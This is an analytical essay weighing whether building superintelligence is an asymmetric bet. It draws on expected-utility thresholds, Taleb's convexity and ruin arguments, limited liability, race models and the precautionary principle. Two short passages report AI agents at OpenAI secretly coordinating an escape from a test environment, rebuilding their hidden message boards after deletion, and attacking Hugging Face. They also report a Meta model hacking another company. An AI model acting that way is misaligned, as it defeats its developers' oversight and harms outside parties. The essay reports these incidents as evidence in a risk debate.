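# When a bet on a transformative technology is asymmetric, and in whose favour

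## What makes a bet asymmetric

An asymmetric bet is one in which the possible gain and loss differ greatly in size, or only one of them can be reversed. Someone who buys a share for $10 can lose at most $10, but the share's price has no fixed upper limit. Someone who drives home drunk saves a taxi fare but risks killing themselves or someone else. People use the same idea when they argue over whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.

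Both sides of that argument claim the asymmetry. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI-risk researcher Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent collapse. Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that both mistakes have downsides, since not building forgoes the benefits and building too fast is reckless. The disagreement is therefore over which mistake is worse, and the answer depends a good deal on how one calculates the losses from each.

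### Expected value and expected utility

The payoff of a choice is what it yields in a given outcome. The choice's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50.

Suppose the world today is worth 1, a successful transition to superintelligence would make it worth 10, and a catastrophe would make it worth 0. Standing still keeps the 1 for certain. Going ahead leads to catastrophe with probability *p* and success with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is 10(1 − *p*). Going ahead therefore has the higher expected value as long as *p* is below 90%, which is the acceptable-risk threshold.

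Few people would take a gamble with an 89% chance of ending everything, partly because a world with ten times as much of everything may not be ten times as good. Economists account for this with utility, a number for how much an outcome matters to whoever is judging it. Expected utility is the same probability-weighted sum, with utilities in place of raw payoffs. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the present still has a utility of 1 and catastrophe 0, but success has a utility of only about 3.16, and the threshold for the chance of catastrophe falls to about 68%.

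Some scales of value have a ceiling. The formula 2*x*/(1 + *x*), for example, gives 0 for catastrophe, 1 for the present and about 1.82 for success (*x* = 10), and it never reaches 2. On this scale, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is 45%. Raising the prize from 10 to a million moves that threshold closer to 50%, but no prize can justify a worse-than-even chance of catastrophe. The limit is 50% because the ceiling is twice the utility of the present. A ceiling of twenty times the present would allow risks of up to 95%, so the acceptable risk depends heavily on where the ceiling is set.

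All three thresholds come from the formula *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the utility gained by success and *L* is the utility lost in catastrophe, both measured from what happens if nobody goes ahead. With linear utility, *G* is 9 and *L* is 1. With the bounded scale, *L* is still 1 but *G* is only 0.82. The possible outcomes are the same in both cases, but the stakes strongly favour speed in the first and slightly favour restraint in the second.

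Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these lines. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Noah Smith, 2026) reproduces a post in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. A bet with a risk a little above 10% passes on all three scales. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Geoffrey Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A bet with that risk passes on the linear and square-root scales but fails on the bounded one, so two people who accept Irving's estimate and agree on every other fact could still disagree about whether to proceed because they use different scales.

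Passing such a test does not make the risk cheap. On the linear scale, cutting *p* from 50% to 40% adds 1 to the expected value, as much as the entire present is worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs existential risk against faster growth in consumption, reaches a related conclusion: society spends far too little on reducing the risk, even under logarithmic utility, which has no upper ceiling. (Logarithmic utility also has no floor. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a modeller who scores extinction as zero consumption gets a threshold of 0%, and has to give extinction some finite score before the scale is of any use.)

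Lopsided stakes are different from long odds. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the dice are "dramatically loaded against us", which is a claim about *p*. Anyone who puts *p* at 95% rejects the example bet on all three scales without needing an argument about asymmetry.

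### Convex and concave payoffs

Much talk of asymmetric bets comes from the trader and essayist Nassim Taleb and concerns a different property, which is how a payoff responds when outcomes become more spread out. In his contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), he describes a convex payoff as one that gains more from variation than it loses. A concave payoff loses more from variation than it gains.

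Suppose a quantity *x* is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a contract pays its holder *x* when *x* is positive and nothing otherwise. The contract pays 0.5 on average. If *x* is instead equally likely to be +3 or −3, its average is still zero, but the contract pays 1.5 on average, because the holder collects the larger gains and doesn't bear the larger losses. The holder has a convex payoff. Someone who bears the losses when *x* is negative and collects nothing when it is positive has a concave payoff, and their average loss rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

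The general rule is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. For a convex function *f* and an uncertain quantity *X*,

E[*f*(*X*)] ≥ *f*(E[*X*]),

where E stands for the average. In words, the average of the payoffs is at least as large as the payoff of the average. For a concave function the sign turns round.

Whether a bet is worth taking depends on its price and the probabilities of its outcomes as well as the shape of its payoff, so a capped downside and unlimited upside are not enough to justify it. If the contract above costs 1, the holder loses 0.5 on average when *x* swings narrowly and gains 0.5 when it swings widely, though the contract is equally convex in both cases. A $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million has a small capped loss and a prize 500,000 times the stake, but its buyers lose half their money on average. An insurance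 company has the reverse position, with a gain capped at the premium and a potentially enormous loss, yet it makes money.

Utility is also a curved function of the payoff, so Jensen's inequality applies to it too. At *p* = 50%, the example bet has an average payoff of 5. For someone whose utility is the square root of the payoff, a certain payoff of 5 has a utility of about 2.24, but the bet's average utility is only 1.58, the same as that of a certain payoff of 2.5. The spread therefore halves the bet's value to this person, though taking it is still better than doing nothing.

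Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, separate the curvature of payoffs from anyone's preferences. A coffee cup has no utility function, but it is fragile because harm accelerates with the size of the shock, so one drop from a metre does more damage than a hundred drops from a centimetre. They call a payoff "antifragile" only if it has large gains and small losses. A payoff with extreme outcomes on both sides counts as fragile, and more so if it has an absorbing barrier, a level from which there is no return. A technology such as superintelligence, which might multiply the value of the world or end it, has extremes on both sides, so anyone who calls it a convex bet because of its potential gains is ignoring the potential losses.

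### Size, ruin, irreversibility and who pays

Size and curvature are easy to confuse because both affect *G* and *L*. Grace and wolajacy both make claims about size, since they say one outcome is much bigger than the other. Curvature is how much extra size still counts, and it can undo a nine-to-one advantage even if no forecast changes.

Ruin is a loss after which no further bets are possible, such as bankruptcy for a gambler or extinction for a species. It differs from a large loss in what can follow it. If a catastrophe destroyed everything of value for ten years, but people then rebuilt and lived at the old level for the remaining ninety years of the century, the century's average value would be 0.9 rather than 0. On the bounded scale, the acceptable-risk threshold would rise from 45% to about 94%. Most of the original catastrophe's harm therefore came from the loss of those later years.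 Whether ruin matters even more over a long run of gambles is a separate question.

Some writers would not average ruin with other outcomes at all. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that if an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the public, its proponents must show that it is almost certainly safe before they go ahead. *The Precautionary Principle* limits this rule to harm that spreads through a whole system and could end in total, irreversible ruin, and leaves local harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

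A choice is irreversible if we cannot undo it after learning more, or can do so only with great difficulty. Every case of ruin is irreversible, but many irreversible losses are small. The loss of one beetle species is permanent but not ruinous, while a deep recession is a large loss but a temporary one. The Rio Declaration, the United Nations statement on environment and development that the same paper cites, refers to "serious or irreversible damage", treating size and permanence as alternatives. Irreversibility matters even when the loss is modest, because keeping a choice open until we know more has value in itself, called the option value of delay. Comparing 10(1 − *p*) with 1 leaves out this value because it treats the choice as now or never. Restraint is reversible only if development can restart. Grace thinks the risk of never restarting is low, while wolajacy expects a pause to cause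 a collapse of investment that would be hard to reverse.

Who bears the losses also matters. Smith reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". That complaint would stand even if the odds were excellent. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly points out that nobody has asked the sick, in whose name people often defend speed, whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

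How the losses are divided also affects when a bet looks worth taking. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* assumes that the danger of deploying a superintelligent system falls by 10% a year with further work, while humanity faces a 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other causes. Waiting another year makes sense if it removes more danger than it adds, which is true until the deployment risk falls to about 1%. But most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about the survival of the species, and their own chance of dying in any given year is much higher. If that chance is 2%, they would launch once the deployment risk fell to about 17%. Even a careful, well-informed person can therefore impose far more risk than is best for everyone else.

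### The choice of baseline

So far we have assumed that the present stays at 1 if we don't go ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects that assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that no option is free of risk, since about 170,000 people die every day and other dangers are growing. He therefore thinks the familiar comparison with Russian roulette is wrong, because the roulette player is healthy and could walk away. He compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40, where *x* is the risk of universal death. That holds for any risk below about 97%. This is the same linear rule as before, with a prize of 35 times the present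 instead of 10.

We can see how much the baseline matters by changing the result of doing nothing in the 1-10-0 example while keeping success at 10 and catastrophe at 0.

| Utility scale | Present stays at 1 | Present has an even chance of falling to 0 | Present rises safely to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| Square root | 68% | 84% | 55% |
| Bounded, 2*x*/(1 + *x*) | 45% | 72.5% | 27% |

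On the bounded scale, whether the gain or the loss is larger depends on the starting point. Measured from a safe present, success gains 0.82 and catastrophe loses 1. If the present instead carries an even chance of collapse, its expected utility is 0.5, so success gains 1.32 and catastrophe loses only 0.5. The highest risk of catastrophe that any prize could justify also rises, from 50% to 75%. If doing nothing led to certain ruin, any chance of success would be worth taking.

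Which baseline is right depends partly on whose losses count. Bostrom and wolajacy both reverse the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and say that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Given ordinary ageing, that is true of each person now alive, but not of humanity as a whole, because new people are born. Bostrom explicitly takes the person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for other work. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species would start from a much safer baseline and get a lower threshold from the same facts.

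Another baseline is what a rival would do. Amodei warns that declining to build may leave AI to authoritarian powers. If a rival would launch anyway, with a 50% chance of catastrophe and the same prize, then launching first is the better choice whenever one's own risk is below 50%, however large the prize or bad the catastrophe, because holding back would no longer preserve the safe present. This holds only if the rival would launch regardless of one's own plans, which is seldom true in a race.

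People who think the asymmetry favours going ahead argue that losses are capped while gains are not, and that delay also leads to deaths. People who think it favours caution argue that ruin outweighs any gain, and that going slowly lets people learn before they commit themselves. Supporters of these arguments disagree about whether humanity faces one gamble or a series, how much risk of catastrophe a better future can justify, whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk, and whether release or delay is harder to undo.

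## The argument that losses are capped and gains are not

The simplest case for speed is that people who back a new technology can lose only what they put in, while a success may pay them back many times over. Investors have long used this reasoning to justify backing companies even though most will fail. The heads of the largest technology firms now use it to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and some apply it to the public as well as to their shareholders.

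### Trial and error as a convex activity

Taleb (2012) argues in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* that people who make discoveries by trial and error owe their success less to luck or foresight than to the shape of their payoffs. His example is a cook who adds a spice to hummus, keeping the new recipe if it tastes better and wasting one bowl if it doesn't. Gerhard Domagk, who helped discover the first antibacterial drugs, worked similarly, testing hundreds of dyes with little idea of how they might act on the body. In both cases more variation brings bigger improvements but no bigger losses, so the payoff is convex.

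One practical rule Taleb draws from this is to make each trial cheap and spread the money over as many trials as possible. If 6% of trials produce a big success, someone who makes a single trial will miss out 94% of the time. Someone who makes ten will miss out 54% of the time, and someone who makes a hundred almost never will.

Another rule is to keep commitments short. Suppose a project gains or loses 1 each year with equal probability. Someone who can keep each year's gain and walk away from each year's loss makes 2.5 on average over five years. Someone who can only accept or reject the total after five years makes about 0.94 on average.

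Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, run their business this way. *In praise of failure*, by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, describes data on investments from 1985 to 2014. About half returned less than the investors had put in, while the 6% that returned at least ten times the stake produced 60% of all returns. A fund with similar results might put $1 million into each of 100 companies and get back nothing from 50, $80 million from another 44 and $120 million from the last six. The fund would double its money, but if those six had failed too, it would have lost a fifth of what it invested.

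The best funds in Evans's data had more losing deals than the others. In *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, Chris Dixon (2015) compares such investors to the baseball player Babe Ruth, who swung as hard as he could and either hit big or missed big. Such investors have to accept the misses because they can't pick the winners in advance. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) argue that nobody can know a new company's chances until someone has invested in it. One of their examples is Google, in which two venture capital firms each invested $12.5 million in 1999, the most either could have lost.

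Some critics object that this is like buying lottery tickets. Taleb replies that lotteries have a known top prize and overpriced tickets, whereas nobody knows the upper limit of what research can yield. That is a good answer when trials are cheap, but even a convex bet can cost too much. In *Trial With Small Error*, a talk at Stanford, Taleb (2013) also says that "trial and error" is a misnomer, because the method works only if the errors are small.

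### Why company heads fear spending too little

In July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, whether the industry was about to build too many data centres. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Pichai replied that for his company "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If Alphabet built too much, he said, it could use the surplus elsewhere in its business, but falling behind would do far more harm. (This works better for buildings and power lines than for chips, which newer ones overtake within a few years.)

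Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, made the same comparison in September 2025. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as saying that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that preparing too slowly was the greater risk. He argued that a company that planned for superintelligence in five years, when it was possible in three, would be badly placed for what he expects to be the most valuable technology in history.

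Whether he is right depends on the odds as well as the stakes. Suppose that building fast wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and that building slowly costs the company a larger sum if it comes early. If the chance of an early arrival is 50%, building fast is the better bet. If the chance is 10%, building fast is better only if building slowly would cost the company more than $1.8 trillion. If half of the surplus infrastructure remained useful, as Pichai suggests some would, that threshold would fall to $900 billion.

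Company heads were still making this case in late 2026, when they were spending much more. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, defended its plan to spend about $200 billion that year and significantly more the next. *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win* (Lake, 2026) quotes her as saying of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late."

These statements are all about what is good for a company, but the public version of the argument is that everyone else gains even when investors lose. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Zuckerberg's remark that railways and fibre-optic cables bankrupted many of their builders but usually proved even more valuable than those builders had hoped. It also quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who recalls that investors in 1990s biotech companies lost money as a group, while the public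 got some life-saving drugs. If AI follows that pattern, shareholders will bear the losses and everyone will share the gains, so the bet will strongly favour the public.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and treats delay as the catastrophic choice. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The magazine's reviewer asks about the lives AI might end, which Andreessen does not count in that statement.

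Zuckerberg made a related argument about countries in August 2026. In his Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead. He says falling behind would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting threat to national security than any specific problem that arises during development. But he accepts that a lab leading by more than a few months might use the time to make its models safer.

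### When failures are small, separate and visible

For trial and error to work as Taleb describes, failures have to be small enough to survive, separate enough that one doesn't cause the rest, and visible soon enough for people to stop. The people who make the bets also have to bear the losses.

AI spending is large even for the biggest companies. *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026) cites estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will invest over $720 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. Alphabet's long-term debt more than quadrupled in a year, to about $98 billion. In the second quarter, Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than its operations brought in, its first such shortfall as a public company.

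Alphabet could still survive a large mistake. Lake also reports that Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 82% in the same quarter, to $24.8 billion. Zuckerberg says that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI either, but that it is an open question how long OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising money. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022) notes that most financial payoffs are convex only over a certain range. A firm that gains from many $1 billion experiments won't necessarily gain from a single $200 billion one.

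Most failures of a released AI product are small too, such as a wrong answer or a broken program. Zuckerberg wants to treat biological risks the same way, with companies tightening their safeguards if harmful examples begin to appear. He points out that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades and have rarely used them to do serious harm. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that he has no plan for a harm that people can't correct by trying again, such as an engineered pandemic. The historical record is some comfort, but most of it comes from a time when expert help was much harder to get. Even Taleb, who champions tinkering, wants near-certainty of safety wherever an error could cause total loss.

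Many bets are safer than one only if they can fail separately. If ten investments each have a 50% chance of failing, all ten will fail about once in a thousand times when their failures are independent, but half the time when they all depend on the same forecast.

Investments in AI are closer to the second case. The Decoder describes how big technology companies invest billions in AI start-ups, which spend the money on cloud services from those same companies. Cheap open models from China could push down everyone's prices at once. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost over $4 trillion in market value, though prices later partly recovered. That September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he was confident in his own company's building plans but worried about the world's. But in such a boom, prudent companies can suffer for the mistakes of others. Failures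 in deployment are also linked, since millions of people may use the same model and run into the same flaw.

Venture capitalists tend to choose fields in which failures show up early. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that as experiments became cheaper, investors made small bets on more start-ups and abandoned more of them. Investment shifted toward innovations whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies, where a first experiment costs more and reveals less. Trial and error therefore has a good record in venture capital partly because investors avoid the cases where it works badly.

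AI developers learn quickly whether a new model is more capable, but they may take much longer to learn whether it is safe. Platformer reports that AI agents inside OpenAI used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and set the boards up again after the company deleted them. Zuckerberg argues that wide release is the remedy, because billions of users would scrutinise the models and more people can find and fix flaws in open software. OpenAI's agents misbehaved before any public release, which gives his argument some support. But users are best at noticing failures that affect them directly, and an agent that hides its behaviour from its developer may hide it from them too.

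### Who pays when the bet fails

A bet can be convex for the company that makes it without being convex for everyone else. Suppose a firm can release a product that has a 60% chance of earning it 100 and a 40% chance of causing 200 in damage, but the firm has only 50 to lose. The damage would bankrupt the firm, and because shareholders have limited liability, the victims couldn't collect the other 150 from them. The firm's expected gain is therefore 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = +40, but the expected gain for society as a whole, including the firm, is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

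More extreme outcomes make the bet more attractive to the firm:

| Gain (60% chance) | Damage (40% chance) | Firm expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | +40 | −20 |
| 150 | 400 | +70 | −70 |
| 150 | 275 | +70 | −20 |

In the second row, society does worse because the damage has grown faster than the gain. In the third row, society's average stays at −20 and only the spread changes, yet the firm's average rises from 40 to 70. The firm has a convex payoff because its losses stop at 50 however bad things get. Society's losses have no such limit, so it gains nothing from the wider spread, and it loses if large harms are worse than proportionally bad.

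With the first row's payoffs, the firm would go ahead with up to a 67% chance of failure, while society should accept no more than 33%. In 1986 the legal scholar Steven Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem, in which the threat of a lawsuit can't fully deter firms from causing damage they couldn't pay for. Requiring the firm to insure against the full 200 would solve the problem, but only if an insurer could cover the loss.

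AI companies have already harmed outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. Limited liability makes little difference in these cases because OpenAI and Meta can afford to compensate their victims, but it would matter a great deal if an accident cost more than the company responsible was worth.

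Even the financial losses may not stay with the people who made the bet. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that by October 2026 the Bank of England had counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

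Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the largest cloud companies exceed $4 trillion. Much of this financing runs through separate legal entities that the companies support with leases and guarantees, which makes it hard to tell who would bear a loss. In a severe shock, investors who had lost money on AI shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, and so push up borrowing costs for governments that had no part in the boom. The Bank thinks that so much borrowing may already be raising interest rates for households and other businesses.

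This is a warning about what could happen. The Bank of England also says that spillovers between markets have been limited so far, that the British financial system has been resilient and that AI investment has supported global growth. Still, when shareholders' losses are capped, lenders bear the next losses, and if enough lenders are in trouble at once, the public may have to bear some too.

### What competition does to the bet

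Competition makes a risky bet look better to a firm, because the firm can lose ground to rivals if it holds back. Suppose the firm in the first example would lose 30 to its rivals if it didn't release the product. It would then release it at up to an 87% chance of failure, though society's limit would still be 33% if the rivals' gains offset the firm's loss. Company heads say they feel this pressure. Amodei said in December 2025 that competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, creates "a lot of pressure to push things", and Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead incredibly valuable.

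In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model such a race, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

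A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The number of teams matters because a team's precautions protect its prize only if it wins, and each extra rival makes that less likely. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, a race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster with two teams and a 75% chance with four. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, lowers the risk with four teams to 50%.

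The teams are less careful when they know more about one another. If they can all see each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, because if it took more, the runner-up could cut its own and overtake. With two teams and the same values of μ and *e*, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This gives some reason to doubt that openness between rivals will make a race safer, although the model leaves out treaties and inspections, which also depend on openness.

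Adding a third team can slightly reduce the risk if enmity is low and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and so can be more careful. The percentages depend on the values chosen for μ and *e*, so we can't use them to estimate how dangerous the real race is.

Zuckerberg draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. He thinks that many competing labs and agents would keep each other in check, and that the greatest danger is a single lab keeping a powerful model to itself. The main difference is that in the 2013 model, whoever finishes first gets everything, while he expects several systems of similar strength to coexist. But he concedes that an AI able to improve itself might become more powerful than everyone else's systems combined, in which case the race would have a single winner,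 as in the 2013 model.

### How much of the gain goes to everyone else

The examples so far understate the case for speed because they assume that society gains only what the firm gains. Most of the benefit of a new technology usually goes to the people who use it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices. Andreessen's manifesto relies on this estimate, though AI for Less Suffering, a site that grades the evidence behind claims about AI, notes that he gives no citation for it.

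Suppose the firm's gain of 100 is only 2% of the total. Society then gains 5,000 if the product succeeds, and its expected value rises from −20 to +2,920. A firm that kept so little of the benefit would probably be too cautious rather than too reckless, and the public might want to subsidise it. Society would break even with a total gain of only 133, in which case the firm's 100 would be about three-quarters of the benefit.

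This reply holds up even if investors do badly. Shontell reports that Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicts the AI boom will most likely end in massive capital destruction in the United States, as cheap Chinese models take business from American ones. Porat calls that illogical when demand exceeds what Alphabet can supply. But if Wood is right, the low prices that cause investors' losses will benefit users everywhere.

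Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of innovation, and a few dominant AI companies might keep much more than 2%. It also measures only how people divided the gains, not how large the losses from a new technology could be. With a 2% share and the same odds as before, the bet remains good for society until the damage passes 7,500, or 75 times the firm's own gain. Many accidents would do far less damage than that, but human extinction would not, because it would destroy the gains from every earlier innovation along with those from AI.

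## The argument that ruin outweighs any gain

Some philosophers, statisticians and lawyers argue that a real chance of human extinction should rule out an action even when the likely result is very good, because extinction would end every other bet too. They first made this argument about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, and others have since applied it to AI.

### Giving priority to the bad forecast

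The philosopher Hans Jonas published an early version of this argument in 1979, in a book whose English title is *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He thought technology had given people the power to change the distant future without the ability to predict it. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, he concluded that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be at stake in a gamble.

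When forecasts conflicted, Jonas wanted decision-makers to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", even if the hopeful forecast had better evidence. He required only that the bad forecast be well founded.

*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) points out that this rule is about what to do, not what to believe. Rendall imagines a doctor treating a patient for moderate acne. One drug will relieve the acne but not cure it, while another has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably give the better result, but the doctor should still prescribe the first.

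The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the criticism that giving extra weight to alarming evidence would distort science. The example is also a reply to this criticism, because the doctor can believe that the second drug usually works and still refuse to prescribe it.

Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, says that scholars generally credit Jonas with the theory behind the precautionary principle, although he never mentions it by name. But Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, notes that under the precautionary principle governments adjust their measures as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. Someone who follows Jonas might therefore never find a good time to end a pause in AI development.

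Jonas wanted to protect human dignity as well as survival. He criticised the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch for hoping that machines would free people from all drudgery, because he thought people would lose their dignity once nothing they did really mattered. Many supporters of superintelligence count a life without drudgery among its benefits, so Jonas might have rejected their bet even if it were perfectly safe.

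### Local harm and systemic harm

Taleb and colleagues defend a narrower rule based on probability theory. They first ask whether a harm can spread. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car doesn't cause others to do the same, and may even make them more careful. But in a pandemic or a banking crisis, each infection or bank failure makes others more likely.

Taleb and colleagues then ask whether a single event could outweigh all the others. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so one person can't make much difference to the total weight of a crowd. But one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined. Statisticians call the extreme ends of a distribution its tails, and say that weight has thin tails and wealth has fat tails. Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harms that are both systemic and fat-tailed.

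They think cost-benefit analysis no longer works for those harms. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so they treat ruin as an infinite harm because it lasts for ever. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so no finite gain can outweigh a risk of ruin, however small.

Under this argument, the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the action, because evidence of ruin would arrive too late to help. Withdrawing a technology after it causes harm, as regulators do with medicines, would be impossible if it had killed everyone. A good safety record also proves little, because people can survive a dangerous gamble by luck, as in Russian roulette.

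In this argument, doubts about the science strengthen the case for caution. Someone who distrusts climate models should expect a wider range of possible temperatures, including more dangerous ones. Taleb likes variation when losses are capped, as with the cook's failed hummus, but when ruin is possible, more variation makes it more likely.

Nuclear power and genetically modified crops show how the rule works. Scientists have studied radiation leaks and meltdowns for decades, and even a terrible reactor accident harms a limited area. Taleb and colleagues therefore accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, but they would apply the precautionary principle if its use grew enough to make the harm global. Jonas, by contrast, counted nuclear reactors among apocalyptic threats.

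Taleb and colleagues argue that modified crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers also plant these crops over huge areas, and by 2014 almost 90% of American corn was modified. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety usually dies out locally before it can spread, but an engineered one can reach farms worldwide within a few years. Taleb and colleagues would therefore severely limit these crops even without evidence that the crops had hurt anyone.

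They are also wary of preventing one danger by creating another, and would rather remove the source of the first. That counts against the common plan of quickly building a powerful but well-behaved AI to protect people from worse ones.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time people do it, and they do it *n* times. They survive every time with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of ruin is

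1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 1% annual risk of ruin compounds to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^100). Over a thousand years, the chance of survival is about 1 in 23,000. Even with a one-in-ten-thousand risk per exposure, the figure that Taleb and colleagues use, the chance of ruin passes 50% after about 6,900 exposures.

They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They don't accept calling a gamble a one-off as a defence, because whatever makes one small risk seem reasonable will make the next seem reasonable too.

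The formula assumes that the risk stays the same and that people never stop taking it. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the yearly risks add up to only 2%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%. As long as no single year makes ruin certain, there is some chance of surviving for ever if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

| Yearly risk of ruin | Ruin within 100 years | Ruin eventually |
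|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | Certain |
| 1%, then 1/2 of 1%, then 1/3 of 1%, and so on | 5% | Certain |
| 1%, halving every year | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, ruin is technically certain, but its probability would take many times the age of the universe to reach 50%.

The mathematics therefore supports a limit on total risk, not a ban on every risk. A society could accept a 2% chance of ruin over its whole history and refuse any gamble that would push the total above that. This would answer the worry about one-offs, but only if later generations kept to the same limit instead of starting again with a new 2%.

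### When the expected loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman made a more technical argument about climate change. In 2009, as Rendall describes, he reviewed 22 studies and warned of a small but significant chance that the world would warm by ten or even twenty degrees. He then proved his "dismal theorem", which shows how such unlikely outcomes can dominate the calculation.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance of 1 degree of warming is 1/2, and the chance halves with each further degree. If the damage from *k* degrees is 1.5^*k*, each further degree adds less to the expected loss than the one before, and the total is 3. If the damage is 3^*k*, each further degree adds more than the one before, because the damage grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected loss is then infinite, even though the chance of more than 20 degrees is less than one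 in a million.

Weitzman's argument starts from the fact that scientists estimate the climate's sensitivity from limited data, which leaves them unsure how widely the possible values are spread. Allowing for that doubt turns a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed one. Weitzman combined this with a utility function in which the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under those assumptions, an extra unit of future consumption has infinite expected value, so people today should in theory give up almost anything to provide it.

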